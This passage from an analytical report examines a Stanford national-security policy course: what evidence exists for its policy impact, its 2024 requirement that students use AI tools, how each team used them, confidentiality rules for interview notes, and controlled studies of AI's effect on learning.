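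These changes address confusion more than workload. The 2022 class had the same reading load, minimum number of interviews and final paper length as the class before it. The final paper became shorter in 2023, but Blank still described the class as exhausting to take and to teach. He regards the pressure as part of the method, and wrote in both 2021 and 2022 that he had never lost a bet by pushing students beyond what they thought reasonable.

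It is hard to judge whether the fixes worked. The student comments Blank published for 2022 and 2023 are all favorable, but five of the 2022 comments carry the students' full names, and few people would criticize their professors under their own name on a professor's website. Anyone thinking of enrolling would learn more from Stanford's course evaluations, or from talking to two or three former students, including one who disliked the class.

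### What happened to the results

On April 5, 2022, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, met students and faculty from the Gordian Knot Center at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The semiconductor team was among those that presented to her. Raud said afterwards that the meeting had shown him "that the government does listen to students" and that a small group project could eventually lead to significant policy changes.

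The center's article about the visit supports the first of these claims but not the second. Hicks praised the setting and the country's defense industry, said that the Pentagon faced many barriers to change, and repeated that adopting new technology faster was one of her priorities. The article does not report that she adopted a student proposal, asked for more work on one or passed one to an office that could use it. The timing of the CHIPS Act is not evidence that the students had any influence either. Congress passed the act four months after the visit, with some money for training semiconductor workers, but the Senate had already approved about $52 billion for the industry in June 2021, before the team existed.

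The same article describes a Hacking for Defense project with stronger evidence. A team in that course built fleet management software for the Air Force, and 29 bases signed letters of interest. The letters were not purchases, but an outsider can count them and ask the bases what happened next. A policy team could collect similar evidence, such as a written reply from the office that would have to carry out its proposal.

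Eric Schmidt, who had chaired Google and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, came to the final class in 2022 to discuss the projects with each team. In the remarks CISAC quotes, he encouraged work on hard problems but did not judge particular proposals. A photograph in the Freeman Spogli Institute's article on the class shows four teammates from fall 2024 meeting Tarun Chhabra in Washington. Chhabra was the National Security Council official who had reviewed the midterm memos two years earlier. The four may have been the team that Blank calls Team NSC Energy, which worked on a council problem about energy for AI, but the caption does not include the team's name or the result of the visit.

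Explaining a proposal to a deputy secretary gives a student valuable practice that few policy courses can offer. Such meetings are weak evidence of a proposal's quality, though, because officials meet students for many reasons, including recruitment and good relations with a university.

None of these accounts connects a law, a regulation, a budget decision or a company to a project from the course. Blank wrote his reports for 2021 to 2023 as each class ended, which was probably too early to record such effects. The reports link to the teams' presentations but not to their papers, which makes it harder for an outsider to match a later policy with a student's recommendation. The effects that can be traced are at Stanford. The South China Sea project led to the present form of the course, and after the 2021 class the teachers decided that the Gordian Knot Center should put more effort into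 developing students.

The evidence about careers is mostly what students said they intended to do. Blank writes that the class "changed the trajectory of many of our students" and that several planned to continue with the center's other programs. Etienne Reche-Ley, who worked on internet censorship in 2022, said the course had inspired him to pursue a career related to national security. A sophomore in 2023 was seriously considering a career in clean energy security. Both spoke around the end of the course, when enthusiasm is likely to be highest, and some students may have enrolled because they already wanted such a career. Many of the students from 2021 to 2023 must have graduated by now, so the center could ask them what jobs they took and whether they had planned on them before the class.

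## How students were required to use AI

The teachers first built AI into the course in fall 2024. Blank writes that the tools had become good and were improving fast, and that Stanford had just set up an "AI Playground" where students could try them. Many students were also using AI in other classes without knowing what their professors allowed. Blank gives most of the credit to Volmar, the former Pentagon official on the teaching team, who used the tools heavily himself and pressed students about them in office hours.

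### The rules

Stanford's Center for Teaching and Learning has published the AI appendix to Blank, Felter and Volmar's syllabus. Students had to use AI and show in their assignments and presentations how it had contributed. The teachers told them to focus on "showcasing the value it added" rather than on defending it. AI use also counted toward the grade. According to Stanford Report, the teachers judged how each team had used AI to form its analysis, organize information and generate insights. Jackson Painter, a master's student, said that other classes had let him use AI if he explained how, but none had expected it every week.

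The reading requirement changed the most from earlier years. After the first lesson, the teachers did not expect anyone to read a complete text. They still assigned a list of policy documents for each session, deliberately making it too long to read, and students had to apply all of it to their team's problem. In the weekly assignments, Blank and his colleagues told students that AI was "the only way you will be able to apply insights" from so much material.

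They defended this as preparation for policy work, where people must gather and use information quickly. But a student who hasn't read a strategy document can't easily tell what a summary leaves out, such as a qualification or a subject the writers avoided. The 2021 exercise, which compared Xi Jinping's secret speech with a newspaper column, depends on the wording, so a summary would spoil it. An instructor copying the rule could still choose one short text a week for everyone to read in full.

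Students also had to support anything they took from AI with data and credible sources. They could earn extra credit for creative uses of the tools or for catching a "hallucination", a false statement presented as fact in a language model's output. Extra credit for catching hallucinations is easy to copy, and it gives students a reason to report AI's mistakes. They otherwise have little reason to do so when their grade depends on showing that AI was valuable.

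### The weekly routine and the number of interviews

From week 2 to week 8, each team had to hold five interviews a week and use AI to combine what it heard with the policy documents. The team wrote up its findings and current hypotheses in a shared document by 11:59 p.m. each Sunday. The whole team also met with one of the three instructors each week, in rotation. The teachers chose some teams each week to give the class a ten-minute update.

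The weekly quota of five interviews adds up to 35 over seven weeks. The syllabus gives the total as 40, so a team that only met the quota would have needed five more in the first week or the last two. In his 2025 post, Blank puts the number at more than 50. None of these figures is a count of a particular team's interviews, and students have reasons to exaggerate. Blank admits in *Lean LaunchPad* that students in that class pad their totals.

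Even 35 interviews is far above the minimum of 20 in earlier years, and the 2024 teams were smaller. A team of three would have had to hold almost 12 interviews per person. AI probably saved time on emails and notes, but the interviews still depended on officials being available.

### The six teams

Every team first used AI to summarize the weekly documents, as the teachers had planned. The teams then found other uses, several of which surprised the teachers.

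| Team | Question |
|---|---|
| OSC | How much financial risk should the Defense Department take when it lends to technology companies or guarantees their loans? |
| FAAST | How can the United States improve and expand FASST, an Energy Department program for AI in science and security? |
| Congress | If the Defense Department had economic instruments of power, which would work best against China? |
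| NavalX | How can the Navy extend its surveillance of ordinary shipping? |
| Alpha Strategy | Could AI provide a decision-making "factory" for the whole government? |
| NSC Energy | How can the United States generate enough power for AI computing in the next five years? |

Team OSC used Claude to find people to interview, including leaders of similar federal credit programs and staff at the congressional and White House budget offices. This is a good use of AI because newcomers often do not know which offices exist, and a wrong suggestion wastes only an email. The team also transcribed some of these leaders' podcast appearances so it could ask about things they had not discussed in public.

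OSC then asked AI to criticize its hypotheses and support the criticism with links to published scholars. A language model can produce an objection to almost anything, but a student can follow a link to check whether the scholar really holds that view and what evidence supports it.

Team Congress could not reach its sponsor at first, so it had an AI tool play a member of a congressional caucus on defense modernization and answer questions. The students found this useful enough to keep holding mock interviews after the first two weeks. Team FAAST also held mock interviews with ChatGPT, giving it detailed instructions about whom to imitate.

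Some controlled evidence supports rehearsing this way. *How assigned AI use before class shapes active student engagement in class* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied 759 MBA students at an American business school. Each student prepared for two randomly chosen sessions out of ten by talking with a voice-based AI discussion partner. After two uses, students volunteered about 31 percent more comments in each later session and reported feeling more comfortable speaking up. The main result measures how often students spoke, and questioning an official differs from joining a class discussion, but both require a student to speak under pressure about unfamiliar material.

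Rehearsal can improve a student's questions, but it cannot supply the official's answers, because a model has no access to what a particular person knows but has never published. Painter similarly said that people know "the little nuances that the AI misses". Blank has since made it a rule in his redesign of Lean LaunchPad that "the live interviews grade the synthetic ones, never the reverse". Teams will run simulated interviews every week and compare them with real ones.

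Team Congress also had more documents than its customized version of ChatGPT would accept, so it used retrieval-augmented generation. With this method, software searches the documents for the passages that best match a student's question and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model then bases its answer on those passages. This lets a team search far more text than the model could take in at once. But if the search misses an important passage, the model answers without it, and the student may not notice.

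NavalX uploaded many interviews to Claude at once and asked for themes the students might have missed. It also used Claude to translate Mandarin texts. In a course about China, this may be one of the most valuable uses, because it lets students use Chinese sources they could not otherwise read. They would still need a Chinese speaker to check any passage their argument depended on.

**Alpha Strategy** in effect tested a small version of its own proposal by using AI to turn a mass of documents into policy advice. The team first had ChatGPT analyze articles one at a time, which took too long. It then moved to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions using documents the user uploads, to search the whole collection and compare documents. It also used custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task, to organize interview notes and map stakeholders.

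The team's experience suggests that AI could help government staff gather and compare information. It is much weaker evidence that AI could speed up the decisions themselves. Agencies often disagree because they have different goals or legal duties, which a better summary does not change. A team continuing the project could examine several slow decisions to see whether officials had been waiting for information or for another agency's agreement. A decision-making factory would mainly help when they had been waiting for information.

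The **NSC Energy** team needed reliable dates as well as reliable figures for supply and demand, because a power plant that takes ten years to build can't solve a five-year problem. The team used ChatGPT to summarize documents and write interview questions, and Claude to compile background research. To work out whom to interview, the students made a flowchart in Mermaid, a program that turns written code into diagrams. ChatGPT wrote the code, so the students didn't have to learn it.

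ChatGPT sometimes made things up, so by the end of the course the team was checking its summaries with the paid version of Perplexity, a search tool that cites its sources. This was sensible because one invented completion date could change the recommendation. Still, both tools can give the same wrong answer, especially if they rely on the same web page. The second tool helps most when it leads the student to open and read an independent source, and the best check on a doubtful summary is usually the original document.

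Blank's written account covers the teams' tools and methods but not their policy recommendations, so readers cannot tell from it whether better research led to better policy. Its product comparisons are also out of date, and the teams sometimes disagreed. For example, the FAAST team found NotebookLM's summaries vague, while the NavalX team thought NotebookLM was the best tool for summarizing.

Blank reports that by spring 2026, every Lean LaunchPad team was using Claude and Granola, which takes notes on conversations. In his new syllabus for that class, he tells students to set up AI agents (programs that can carry out multi-step tasks on their own) before the first session. Students now need less help moving text between tools than the 2024 class did, but more practice checking work they did not watch the AI do.

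### Interview notes and confidentiality

The syllabus forbade students to enter interviewees' names or any confidential information into AI tools. The teachers called doing so a breach of trust with sponsors and interviewees, and told students to assume that companies would train models on anything entered into the tools. In the same syllabus, they also told teams to use AI to find patterns in their interviews. To follow both instructions, students had to remove names and confidential details from their notes first.

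At least three teams used AI to process interview material. FAAST used it to synthesize interviews, while Alpha Strategy and NavalX used it to organize or summarize their notes. NavalX also uploaded interviews in bulk. Blank does not describe NSC Energy using AI this way. He also does not mention whether the students removed names, whether the interviewees had agreed to this use, or whether the teachers checked.

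Even so, the practice was probably widespread, because he writes that NavalX used ChatGPT for such tasks "like all teams". His account is not evidence either way about whether everyone followed the rule.

Removing a name may not be enough to hide a person's identity. If a note refers to the head of a particular loan program, anyone can look up who that is. FAAST liked ChatGPT's temporary chat feature because OpenAI would not use the conversation to train its models. That addresses the teachers' stated worry about training, but the text still goes to an outside company, and the rule banned entering any confidential information.

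The AI Playground offered more protection. Stanford says that whatever users enter there stays within the university's environment. The university's information security office first recommended it for low- and moderate-risk data, according to Stanford's *AI Playground* notice, and Stanford later approved it for high-risk data. But a government sponsor or an interviewee might still object to having their information entered there. In the redesigned Lean LaunchPad, students must get recorded or written permission before recording an interview. Students in a policy course could also ask then for permission to process the notes with AI.

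### Did AI help the students learn?

Blank concluded that AI "vastly enhanced and accelerated learning of all teams". The students quoted by Stanford Report were also enthusiastic. Nuri Capanoglu compared ChatGPT to a fifth teammate and said it was as if his team of four had become a team of fifty.

These are informed opinions, but the class had no comparison group because every team used AI. The teachers had also raised the number of interviews and brought in a new instructor, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. Blank does not report testing what students could do without the tools. The grading rewarded students for presenting AI as useful, which makes their praise less informative.

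In April 2026, Blank wrote that dependence on ChatGPT had lowered the quality of insights in Lean LaunchPad, where teams were having AI write their emails, slides and weekly summaries. By June he saw shallower understanding in every team. Those students were building products, and he thought polished prototypes had misled them. A polished memo could mislead a policy student in the same way.

Controlled studies of AI in teaching have produced conflicting results. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), a University of Maryland randomized trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, is the most negative of the recent ones. Half the instructors added an AI tutor to their courses in fall 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered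 final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

The trial resembles the Stanford class in some ways. The tutor ran on GPT-4o, which dates from the same period as the Stanford tools, and used retrieval-augmented generation to search course materials. According to the conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, students asked for information, explanations or solutions in about 74 percent of requests, and for feedback on their own work in fewer than 1 percent. Stanford's teams also started by asking for summaries, though several later asked for criticism.

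But the differences are larger. Maryland's students could ignore the tutor, and Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15 percent of those with access ever used it. If the tutor harmed only its users, the average fall of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses would mean an average fall of nearly 2 among users, which is hard to believe. Perhaps offering the tutor changed how other students studied or how instructors taught, or perhaps the estimate is wrong. Either way, the trial is poor evidence about a small class in which teachers required students to use AI, coached them in using it and discussed the results with them every week.

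*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison because its instructors, like Stanford's, designed the AI use for their own classes. In eight of the 55 classes, students questioned simulated stakeholders. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. However, the courses were in applied science, technology and mathematics, and the trial was too small to show which uses of AI had helped. It supports the general approach of letting teachers design the tools, but not any particular Stanford exercise.

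Two smaller experiments are relevant to the reading rule. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave some of 334 students an AI tutor along with a textbook, and access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates who learned a new topic with AI gained 0.25 standard deviations, an effect that lasted at least a week. Both results are evidence against the fear that AI always weakens learning. But the students in the first experiment used AI alongside a text, while Stanford's students could use it instead of reading the text.

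In Blank's redesign of Lean LaunchPad, any team member should be able to explain the team's customers, evidence and main contradictions without opening a laptop. The same check would suit the great power course well. A teacher could ask each student to explain one of the assigned documents and defend the team's proposal. If the teachers also varied which weeks each team used AI, as Wang and colleagues did with their MBA students, they could compare answers from weeks with and without it. With only six teams a year, they would need several years of results to learn much.
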